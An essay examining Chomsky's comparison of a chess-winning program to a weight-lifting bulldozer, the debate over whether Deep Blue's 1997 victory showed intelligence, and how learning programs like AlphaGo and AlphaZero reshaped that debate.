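# Chomsky's bulldozer comparison and the objection that Deep Blue's win showed nothing about intelligence

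## What Chomsky wrote before the match, and how it came to be quoted about it

The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in *Powers and Prospects* (1996) that a computer program able to beat a chess grandmaster is "about as interesting as a bulldozer that can 'win' the Olympic weight-lifting competition". People usually quote this line when discussing Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in 1997. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, calls this the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play.

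When quoted in that setting, the bulldozer comparison stands for the brute-force objection, the broad view that a win achieved through fast, massive calculation is no sign of intelligence. Chomsky's own argument was narrower, and he published it before the match.

### The passage and its date

The sentence comes from the book's first chapter, "Language and Thought: Some Reflections on Venerable Themes" (page 40 of the 1999 electronic edition). Pluto Press published the book in Britain in 1996. In the preface, Chomsky traces the chapter to a lecture he gave at the University of New South Wales in January 1995. He reconstructed the essays from informal notes and transcripts and added later material to some of them, so the comparison may date from the lecture or from the revision. He may also have used it earlier, and his 1993 book *Language and thought* has nearly the same title as the chapter.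 The comparison was in print by 1996, so it can't have been a verdict on Kasparov's defeat.

Chomsky was not making a forecast either when he wrote of a program that "could" beat a grandmaster. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, had beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, six years before the lecture. Kasparov, the world champion, won both of his games against Deep Thought in 1989 and took his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by 4–2. But according to *The main tasks of a semiotics of artificial intelligence*, he became in that match the first champion to lose a game to a program under tournament conditions.

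Chess had by then been a test case for machine intelligence for half a century. *Computers and chess masters* traces the idea to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1946 treated a chess-playing machine as the symbol of a thinking one, and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who made the first thorough analysis of computer chess. Shannon accepted that artificial intelligence should aim to emulate human thought in games like this, but the machine he proposed would search exhaustively through a tree of moves and replies, whereas a human player considers only a few promising ones. From the start, then, building a machine that played chess well was a separate project from building one that played as people do. Some researchers had lost faith in the game before Chomsky spoke. The programme of the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a session on computer chess at the main international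 conference on artificial intelligence, lists David Wilkins as speaking on the limitations of chess and recommending the board game Go instead.

### The argument around the sentence

Chomsky comes to chess while discussing what he calls a unification problem, which is how the computational procedures of the mind relate to the cells of the brain. The sciences normally study each level on its own terms and look for a way to connect them, and sometimes one side has to change first. Chemistry, for example, was unified with physics only after quantum theory had remade physics. He contrasts this method with an approach he finds "close to senseless", which is to separate the study of mind from biology and look for tests to settle whether an object is intelligent, plays chess, or understands Chinese. The model for these tests is the Turing test, which a machine passes if observers cannot tell its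 performance from a person's.

Chomsky treats the question of whether a computer really plays chess like the question of whether an aeroplane really flies. Both depend on how far speakers choose to stretch a word. He remarks that a long-jump champion's "flight" is only an order of magnitude shorter than a champion chicken's. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no discovery about either machine could show this usage to be wrong. If someone mistook a submarine for a whale, nobody would learn anything about whether submarines swim. Likewise, a jury that mistook a program for a human chess player would learn nothing about whether programs think. Chomsky therefore puts "beat" and "win" in inverted commas, neither granting nor denying that a program or a bulldozer can be a competitor.

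Chomsky does not object to simulating living things in order to understand them. Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century builder of automata, made a clockwork duck that appeared to eat and digest. According to Chomsky, Vaucanson wanted to state and test a theory of how ducks digest, not to fool an audience. The duck is an awkward example, since by most historical accounts it digested nothing and its droppings were loaded beforehand, but Chomsky's principle does not depend on it. His modern examples of such work are sounder: David Marr's computational theory of vision, Robert Berwick's work on parsers, and robotics that aims to find out how a person reaches for a cup.

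Chomsky also approves of machines that are useful but explain nothing. He calls building factory robots and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job) "as legitimate as making bulldozers". He thus introduces the bulldozer as an example of respectable engineering, and puts it in the Olympics in the next sentence. He thinks it would interest nobody that an observer had mistaken a bulldozer's work for a person's. A program's victory over a grandmaster is just as uninteresting, because it adds nothing to our understanding of human players and does no useful work.

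Chomsky had already expressed this view in a letter of February 1993 to the philosopher Ullin Place, printed in Chomsky and Place (2000), *The Chomsky-Place Correspondence 1993-1994*. He wrote that leading figures in artificial intelligence had been promising for forty years that if you throw a big and fast enough machine at a problem you do not understand, maybe something will happen. "Maybe, but no scientists are holding their breath," he added. As in the book, he makes two exceptions. He has no criticism of expert systems, and he praises Marr for applying the field's techniques to real scientific problems.

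The argument assumes, though the chapter doesn't say so, that chess programs are not models of how people play. That was true of the strongest programs but not of all of them. At the 1991 panel, Robert Levinson later described Morph, which learned patterns from its own games with very little guidance about what to look for, in a framework described in the panel's programme as "cognitively-inspired". Chomsky's standard concerns a program's design and purpose rather than its results, so Morph could have deserved a psychologist's attention even if it lost every game, while a champion built for speed would deserve none.

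A chess program could also be interesting in a way that Chomsky's two categories leave out, by refuting a theory about what the game requires. Suppose a psychologist had held that nothing could play grandmaster chess without the judgement that human grandmasters use. A program that did it by calculation would prove the psychologist wrong. It would show nothing directly about how grandmasters think, but it would show that a grandmaster's success is not enough to prove that he uses such judgement.

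### The reply from Turing's readers

Chomsky claims Turing as an ally on the point about words. He relies on a phrase from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that introduced the test, in which Turing says he believes the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing opens the paper with that question. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" depends on how people commonly use the words, he argues, the answer will have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. He therefore replaces the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes over one of the parts, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

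A 2013 blog essay, *Fair play for machines*, objects that Chomsky misuses Turing's phrase. In an interview that year, according to the essay, Chomsky took Turing to mean that the whole issue of thinking machines was of no interest. Turing plainly cared about it. The essay reads his test as a way to remove prejudice from the judgement, since an interrogator who could see the computer would mark it down, and cites his earlier remark that "fair play must be given to the machine". On this reading, Turing dismissed the old question because it kept people stuck in confusions about the words, and he expected their attitudes to change. The essay then applies the principle of equal treatment to Watson, a later IBM machine. It argues that everyone counts Ken Jennings as intelligent because of his success on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, so Watson, which beat him at it, should count as intelligent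 too. The same reasoning would apply to Deep Blue and Kasparov.

The complaint is a fair criticism of the interview, as the essay reports it, but a weaker one of the book. In the book, Chomsky quotes Turing's dismissal of the question whether machines can think, along with his prediction that within fifty years usage would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Chomsky correctly presents this as a forecast about language. But "a question of decision, not fact" is Chomsky's gloss, not Turing's phrase. Both find the word "think" muddled, but Turing thought he had found a better question and devoted his paper to it, while Chomsky thinks the replacement is no better than the original.

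Turing's paper also compares a man with a more powerful machine. Turing wrote that he did not wish "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane", and he praised his game for drawing a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He put chess on the intellectual side. One of his sample questions is a small endgame problem, which the witness solves after a pause of fifteen seconds by giving mate with the rook. The bulldozer comparison puts chess on the physical side, with lifting and racing, and Turing and Chomsky would have had to argue about whether it belongs there. The comparison cannot settle that question, because anyone who makes it has already assumed that beating someone at chess and out-lifting them are the same sort of achievement.

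Turing had already accepted part of Chomsky's point. He allowed that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this a very strong objection to his game, since such a machine could fail it despite being able to think. If such a machine is possible, its thinking might teach us nothing about our own.

### Three claims in one sentence

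That possibility separates two claims that readers of the bulldozer comparison tend to confuse. The claim about explanation is that we learn nothing about how human minds work from a machine's win. The claim about intelligence is that the winning machine is not intelligent. A third claim, about progress, is distinct from both. It is a prediction of sorts that the win does not bring machines with broad abilities any closer.

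Chomsky's text directly supports only the claim about explanation. The whole passage is about what would count as understanding the mind, and the bulldozer comparison ends a paragraph about which models provide that understanding.

Chomsky could not consistently claim that Deep Blue was unintelligent. He had just said that whether a program thinks is a choice of words, and on that view "no, it does not" is as empty an answer as "yes, it does". Someone who quotes him to prove that Deep Blue was unintelligent is treating that choice of words as a fact.

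The passage does not discuss whether chess programs represent progress, but the next paragraph contains material for an argument. In it, Chomsky doubts that people have a single set of problem-solving procedures that work on any task, an assumption he finds in psychologists as different as Skinner and Piaget. The brain looks to him like a collection of highly specialised subsystems. If there is no general mechanism of intelligence, a program that masters one game need not be a step towards a program that masters everything. Chomsky does not draw this conclusion, and it would need a further premise, since engineers could design a machine that works differently from the brain.

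Chomsky's letters to Place come closer to a view about the future, though they discuss connectionism, the modelling of the mind with networks of simple connected units, rather than chess. Place suggested that the two of them simply disagreed about how the work would turn out, and observed that someone who says a thing can eventually be done runs less risk of being proved wrong than someone who says it can't. Chomsky found this misleading. Instead of defending a forecast, he returned to what makes good science, replying that the more important disagreement was over whether there was any point in toying with ideas that had no evidence behind them.

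### How the line travelled

In January 2003 Kasparov was about to play another program, Deep Junior, in a six-game match for $1 million, and newspapers and blogs were again asking what such matches prove. On 28 January Washington Monthly's *Man vs. Machine….Who Cares, Anyway?* reported that Chomsky "once said" that a computer beating a grandmaster was about as interesting as a bulldozer winning an Olympic weight-lifting competition. The post gives the remark without quotation marks or a source. The paraphrase is close, but it loses Chomsky's point about usage because it omits his quotation marks around "beat" and "win".

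The context in which Chomsky's remark was quoted changed its meaning more than the wording did. According to the post, people in the early days of computing had considered chess a step towards true artificial intelligence, but nobody believed this any longer. The post then cites Chomsky as confirmation, using a remark about explanation as evidence for a claim about progress. The writer was not entirely convinced by the remark, because John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore, has a legend about his contest with a steam drill, and a chess computer is surely at least as interesting as a drill.

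Mickey Z's column *IBM's Gambit Declined*, from about the same time, leaves out the bulldozer but quotes Chomsky at some length, again without a source. The quotations match the book's reasoning but are blunter. Chomsky says that whether machines play chess is a question about "sharpening and altering usage". He treats whether a chess program could teach us something about human thought as a separate question, and answers "certainly not". He also supplies the premise missing from the chapter, that the better programs simply exploit the speed of computers. He then describes grandmasters sitting for years and programming in answers to just about every possible problem, which greatly overstates the role of stored answers. The column also quotes a more accurate account by a *New York Times* reporter, in which programs use some chess knowledge but mostly sift through millions of positions a second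 and assign a value to each.

Mickey Z then declares it a "simple reality" that computers cannot think, which does not follow from what Chomsky wrote. So within a few weeks, one writer had used Chomsky to support the claim about progress and another to support the claim about intelligence.

Another version, with a front-end loader instead of a bulldozer, circulates under Chomsky's name. Its date and occasion are unknown, so the 1996 sentence is safer to quote.

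By 2013 Chomsky was talking about Deep Blue by name. In *Noam Chomsky on AI*, Danaylov (2013) lists the topics of a half-hour interview, including why Chomsky thinks Deep Blue and Watson are "little more than PR". The phrase is the interviewer's, but the sentiment is credible, since Chomsky had told Place twenty years earlier that artificial intelligence was "largely PR hype". *Fair play for machines* reports a slightly milder verdict from the same interview, that if work like Deep Blue had yielded any scientific insight, it was into computer engineering.

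Danaylov does quote directly a short argument Chomsky made about programs. Chomsky told him that a program is a theory written in an arcane notation that a machine can execute, and that it should be judged like any other theory, by whether it gives insight and understanding. "These theories don't," he said, and he put a theory of being smart "eons away". Chomsky was repeating his claim about explanation seventeen years later, now with Deep Blue in mind. His standard here is stricter than in the chapter, which accepted a useful program as honest engineering without requiring it to be a theory of anything.

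## Deep Blue's win in 1997 and the argument over brute force

The 1997 match had six games, played between 3 and 11 May. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match. An essayist in the Washington Examiner made the brute-force objection, writing that when computers play chess they do not reason or think but "simply calculate". The strength of this objection depends partly on what Deep Blue was calculating.

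### How Deep Blue chose a move

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine, described it in a 2002 paper called *Deep Blue*. The version that beat Kasparov consisted of 30 linked IBM computers, each driving 16 chips built for nothing but chess. Together the 480 chips could examine about 200 million positions a second. (Some articles from 1997 put the number of chips at 256.)

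Deep Blue used game-tree search, a method of exploring moves and replies that Shannon (1950) had worked out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The method needs an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a number to a position without searching further. Shannon's illustrative rule scores a position as White's total minus Black's. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each badly placed pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move.

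The program assumes that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move worth +1. A program that could search to the end of the game would need no evaluation function, but Shannon showed that such a search was hopeless. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰.

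Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. The team used thousands of master games to set the weights and tuned them by hand with the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the designers called chip speed "secondary" and ranked it below fitting everything onto one chip. They meant to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books.

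Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead, counting a move by each side as one, but its designers had it follow some lines further, such as those where a player has only one reasonable reply. A few of these ran to twenty moves or more. It also had stored knowledge of openings and endgames. Its opening book held about 4,000 positions, and an "extended book" summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. Its endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces and many with six.

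### How much of this was brute force

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) writes in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that a player typically has about 35 legal moves. If every position offered exactly 35, a program that examined every sequence 12 half-moves ahead, six for each player, would reach 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, final positions. At 200 million positions a second, this would take about 535 years for a single move, and a machine a thousand times faster would still need about six months.

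Alpha-beta pruning, a technique from the 1950s, finds the same move with far less work. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has established that White's first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move gives −7. It can drop the second move without examining Black's other two replies, because Black already has a reply that makes the move worse for White than +1. If the same happens with the third move, the program scores five positions instead of nine.

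With *b* legal moves in each position and an even number *d* of half-moves, the search must examine at least 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions. This gives 5 for Shannon's example and about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, for the chess example. Deep Blue could examine that many in about 18 seconds, and it had around three minutes for an average move.

A program reaches this best case only if it looks at the best move first at every point in the tree, and a program that could always do that wouldn't need to search. If it took the moves in random order, it would have to examine about 35⁹ positions by the usual estimate, which would take Deep Blue four and a half days. Rules of thumb about chess close most of the gap between random order and the best case. One is to try captures first. Van Gelder gives another for finding checkmates, which is to start with the moves that leave the opponent the fewest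 replies.

So "brute force" describes the amount of calculation well enough but not the way Deep Blue used it. With speed alone, it would have needed centuries more. Its defenders sometimes overstated how closely it resembled a human player. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who in 1957 had predicted a computer champion within ten years, told a *New York Times* reporter in 1996 that Deep Blue was a thinker because it was selective. According to the story, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, it could recognise and discard useless possibilities, as a human player does. But alpha-beta pruning discards a line only when it provably cannot change the choice of move, whereas a human player drops a line because it looks bad, and may be wrong.

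Search and evaluation together could produce moves that looked like judgement. In the second game of 1997, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two pawns to move a bishop where it shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov thought this too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a person had intervened, which IBM denied. He said afterwards that he had lost more to the machine's ability to evaluate positions than to its speed. Yet seven moves after the bishop move, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square and allowed a draw, but Kasparov missed it and resigned.

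An opponent's impression that a program is intelligent is weak evidence that it is. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence in 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn with no forced way to win it back. He was also impressed by a strange move late in the first game of 1997. By one account, a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it picked a legal one at random. Chomsky's doubts about what an observer's mistake can prove seem reasonable here.

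### Did grandmasters program in the answers?

In Mickey Z's 2003 column on ZNetwork, Chomsky says chess programs win because computers are fast and grandmasters have programmed in the answers. These explanations don't fit together well, because a program that looked up its answers would need a large memory more than a fast processor.

Chomsky is right that grandmasters helped. Besides Benjamin, IBM had Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian working on the openings. The opening book and the endgame databases do consist of stored answers, although computers rather than grandmasters worked out the endgame answers.

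He is wrong about the rest of the game. Shannon had considered a machine with a "dictionary" giving the right move for every position, perhaps supplied by a chess master, and rejected it because there are about 10⁴³ positions. Deep Blue's opening book had 4,000 positions. In the second game of 1997, its first nine moves came from the book, and the extended book guided it until about move 19. After that it had to find its moves by searching, until Kasparov resigned at move 45. When grandmasters tuned the evaluation function, they weren't supplying answers either, since they could not know which positions it would have to score.

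This error hardly weakens Chomsky's claim about explanation, because neither a giant dictionary nor a search through billions of positions is a plausible model of Kasparov. It matters more to people who quote Chomsky to support the claim about intelligence. Deep Blue found good moves in positions that no grandmaster had ever seen, which makes it harder to deny it intelligence than if it had merely looked up what grandmasters told it.

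### Sceptics who said it could not think

IBM itself said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Richard Korf (1997) reports in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that the company gave this answer in its list of frequently asked questions. Korf thought that IBM was equating artificial intelligence with the simulation of human thought. The answer was correct by that standard, but Deep Blue used alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, which is one of the field's oldest techniques. Korf suspected that the company was avoiding the term because it had acquired a bad reputation.

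David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made the claim about intelligence outright in *Time*, when the match was level with one game to play. He granted that people have to think to play chess. But they also have to think to do arithmetic, he argued, and we don't conclude from this that calculators have minds, only that arithmetic doesn't require one. In his view, Deep Blue had no mind because it didn't want, fear or enjoy anything. The philosopher John Searle had similarly argued in the *New York Times* story that human intelligence requires consciousness, and said he saw no more sign of it in Deep Blue than in his pocket calculator.

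These arguments have almost nothing to do with brute force. Gelernter thought computers might one day be better than people at nearly everything and still have no minds, so a program that chose its moves exactly as Kasparov did would not have persuaded him. He could have written the same article if Kasparov had won. The match also gives no reason to change the view that a thing can be intelligent without wanting anything.

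Searle also called chess mathematically trivial because every position has a best move. That is true in principle, but as Shannon had pointed out, nobody has a practical way to find that move in general, so both Kasparov and Deep Blue had to choose their moves without one.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program made only for chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After the 1996 match, Ernest Davis quoted this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and considered it thoroughly disproved. He wrote that Deep Blue could produce moves of extraordinary quality but could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

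Hofstadter had changed his mind as well. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times* in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a player can bypass deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings. His conclusion goes further than the evidence. Deep Blue's play showed that champion chess doesn't require *general* intelligence, but it didn't settle whether the machine was doing some narrower kind of thinking.

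Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter compares flying to winning at chess and flapping to thinking, whereas McDermott compares flying to thinking and flapping to the human way of thinking. No game of chess could settle this disagreement, and Chomsky would say that the only question is how far to extend the word "think".

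McDermott, a computer scientist, called Deep Blue only "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area. But he rejected the usual reason for dismissing it, that it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely in comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. We call him insightful because the right one simply occurs to him, but we would call a computer blind if we watched it go through all 10,000. I find no good answer to this argument in the sceptics' articles.

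In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), the Tufts philosopher Daniel Dennett asked people who said that machines don't really play chess, "what would be really playing chess?" He wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers didn't know when to accept a draw. He answered the objection about brute force by saying that Kasparov's brain was also, so far as anyone knew, a massively parallel search engine, with outstanding ways of avoiding unlikely lines. Kasparov also relied on what players, coaches and books had passed down to him, much as Deep Blue relied on work its designers had done in advance.

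Dennett's question is hard to answer without naming some ingredient, such as boredom or fear of losing, that makes no difference to the moves. His account of Kasparov's brain is less convincing. He argues that since nobody knows how Kasparov plays, there is no evidence that Kasparov's methods are very unlike Deep Blue's, but by the same reasoning there would be no evidence that they are alike. He also says that neurons know nothing about chess and so must use brute force of some sort. In that sense every physical chess player uses brute force, and the phrase no longer distinguishes between players. McDermott, by contrast, was inclined to agree that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue does.

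### Sceptics who said it led nowhere

Robert Levinson, whose learning program Morph had featured at the 1991 panel, was willing to place Deep Blue "somewhere on the scale of 'intelligence'". But in UC Santa Cruz's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, he complained that it lacked autonomy and adaptability. It could not assess its own errors, generalise from experience or explain why it had won. This is mainly the claim about progress. The match supports his point about adaptability, since it was IBM's team that adapted the program between games, as the rules allowed. But Morph, which had the qualities he wanted, could only occasionally beat novice tournament players. No program in 1997 both learned chess for itself and played it superbly, though later programs did.

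John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected to what the pursuit of victory had done to research. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

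McCarthy gave examples of what the field had neglected. Early programs selected promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do. Programmers abandoned this approach around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves, and computers had become fast enough to examine every move. Someone later told McCarthy that Deep Blue did some selecting deep in its search. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy thought they would play almost as well on a board 8 squares by 32 as on a normal one, but that the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

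McCarthy's complaint is close to Chomsky's claim about explanation, but McCarthy wanted to explain more. He wanted to learn about the mechanisms of intelligence in general, and he thought chess was an excellent way to do it. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers could win only through better ideas. He also had reason to doubt that Deep Blue's methods would carry over to harder problems such as the board game Go, where a position can offer up to 361 moves, too many for a program to examine them all.

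Van Gelder disagreed with both the alarmists, who saw Deep Blue as the vanguard of an army of superhuman intellects, and those he called deflationists, who thought the match no more interesting than one between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. He argued that Deep Blue had real intelligence, but only in one formal domain, where the rules are exact and nothing outside the board matters. He considered common sense a different kind of intelligence and guessed that machines might take centuries to acquire it. That guess now looks wrong, but he was right that skill at chess did not supply common sense.

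Van Gelder and McCarthy disagree about how chess programs reached the top. Van Gelder says that they did so only once scientists understood how people play so well and had transferred some of that understanding to the machine. McCarthy says that they did so by dropping human methods. Deep Blue's design partly fits both accounts. Its evaluation function contained much of what grandmasters know about good and bad positions, but its search did not imitate the way they decide which moves to consider. Because the designers used the grandmasters' conclusions but not much of the thinking behind them, the machine explains little about human players.

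### Where the weight-lifting comparison fails

Many people had believed that playing chess well required a mind, but nobody believed that about lifting heavy weights, so a bulldozer that won at the Olympics would prove nobody wrong. Shannon wrote in 1950 that people generally considered skilful play to require "thinking", and that a successful program would force us either to admit the possibility of mechanised thinking or to restrict our concept of thinking further. Hofstadter still expected in 1979 that a champion program would need general intelligence. Deep Blue's win therefore counted against a belief about chess that intelligent people held. The helicopter comparison has the same defect as the bulldozer one, since no one thought that pole-vaulting required a mind.

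A calculator is a better comparison than a bulldozer, and Gelernter and Searle both used one. People use their minds to do arithmetic, but calculating machines can do it without one. Gelernter drew the same lesson from Deep Blue, which he called an intellectual milestone because machines could now do something that people had thought only minds could do. He could therefore deny that Deep Blue had a mind and still find its victory interesting.

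The comparison also makes the win look like a matter of power alone. A bulldozer beats a weight-lifter by applying more force, which is what the sport measures. Deep Blue calculated far more than Kasparov could, but chess doesn't measure how much a player calculates, and the machine needed good pruning and a good evaluation function to make its speed useful.

Chomsky has a point about contests. People hold weight-lifting competitions to compare human bodies, and a machine free of their limits isn't taking the same test even if it obeys the same rules. Searle said much the same about chess, which he called a great game for us because our minds can't see the solution. This is a good reason to keep separate championships for people and machines, but not to expect that a machine's win will teach us nothing about what the game requires.

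## Programs that learned to play, from AlphaGo in 2016

### Why Go was supposed to be different

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) presented Go as the game at which Deep Blue's approach would fail. It predicted that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as real intelligence.

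Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has more moves to search. A Go player has about 200 to choose from on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. Looking 14 moves ahead, seven for each side, gives 200¹⁴ sequences. Pruning cuts this to about ten thousand trillion by the article's estimate, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would still need a year and a half for one move. Go positions are also harder to score. Adding up territory reveals much less than adding up the pieces in chess, because a single stone can turn a large enclosure into a captured group.

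David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves a turn. Even so, the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program within a few months, and that a computer champion might be a hundred years away. In 2002, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, Fotland added that writing a strong Go program would teach us more about making computers think like people than writing a strong chess program. He hoped Go would provide the kind of insight that Chomsky said nobody would get from chess.

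Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, disagreed about the method and proposed using brute force to master Go too, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. But as late as 2014, *Go-bot, Go*, by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, described Go as a game that programmers had still not mastered.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, changed this. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to deal with the two obstacles.

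A policy network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained one on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted an expert's move 57% of the time. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to make winning moves more likely. A value network looks at a position and estimates who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

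AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position through repeated simulations. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result of earlier simulations through that move and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the program has already tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.4, *P*/(1 + *N*) falls from 0.4 to 0.04 after nine visits. The program will then choose an untried move with a probability of 0.05 over it if their average results are the same.

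When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a cruder policy plays out from there. It uses the score to update every move on the path. When the search ends, it plays the move it has visited most.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Taylor (2016) calls Lee the world's best player in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*.

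Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and they call this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". AlphaGo was closer in one respect, because it concentrated on moves that looked promising. But running its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than traditional scoring rules, and the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Fotland was right that fast search would not be enough, but programmers did not have to supply the missing judgement themselves, as he had expected.

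### AlphaZero and the cost of learning

AlphaGo had still started from human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play and the rules, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A single network produces both the move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the result. The program plays itself, using tree search to choose each move, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

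(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises forecasts that differ from the result *z*, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's probabilities **π**, and the third penalises large values of the network's parameters *θ*. The search usually finds better moves than the network's initial choices, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network then guides the next search better.

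AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version of AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish and 200 million for Deep Blue. If brute force is measured in positions per second, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with far less of it.

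Much of the calculation had taken place beforehand, during training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games and 64 more to train the network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives AlphaZero's training total as 44 million games. That is about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for sixty years.

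### From "only calculation" to "only one game"

No documented case has turned up of anyone notable applying the bulldozer comparison itself to AlphaGo. The wider complaint did return, with less emphasis on calculation. Chen, Sinofsky and Chokshi (2016) asked why people were so excited about a computer winning "yet another game" in *The Dream of AI Is Alive in Go*, notes to a podcast that the venture capital firm a16z recorded during the Lee Sedol match. They observed that nothing big had followed in general artificial intelligence after earlier victories, but left open whether this time would be different. Their doubt was about progress and would apply to any program that won a game, however it chose its moves.

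AlphaZero partly answers the objection to Deep Blue, because the same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. However, DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only the learning method was general. A human chess champion new to Go would also lose to club players but, unlike the network, could understand an explanation of the rules.

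Another complaint was that such programs succeed only through massive training. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the idea that it is better to design learning networks and give them massive computer power than to devise a specialised structure for the computation. The complaint is a fair criticism of how efficiently AlphaZero learned, but it has little bearing on how well AlphaZero understood chess after training, just as a slow student may still end up knowing the subject.

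### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much calculation a program could skip during a game. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through any replies.

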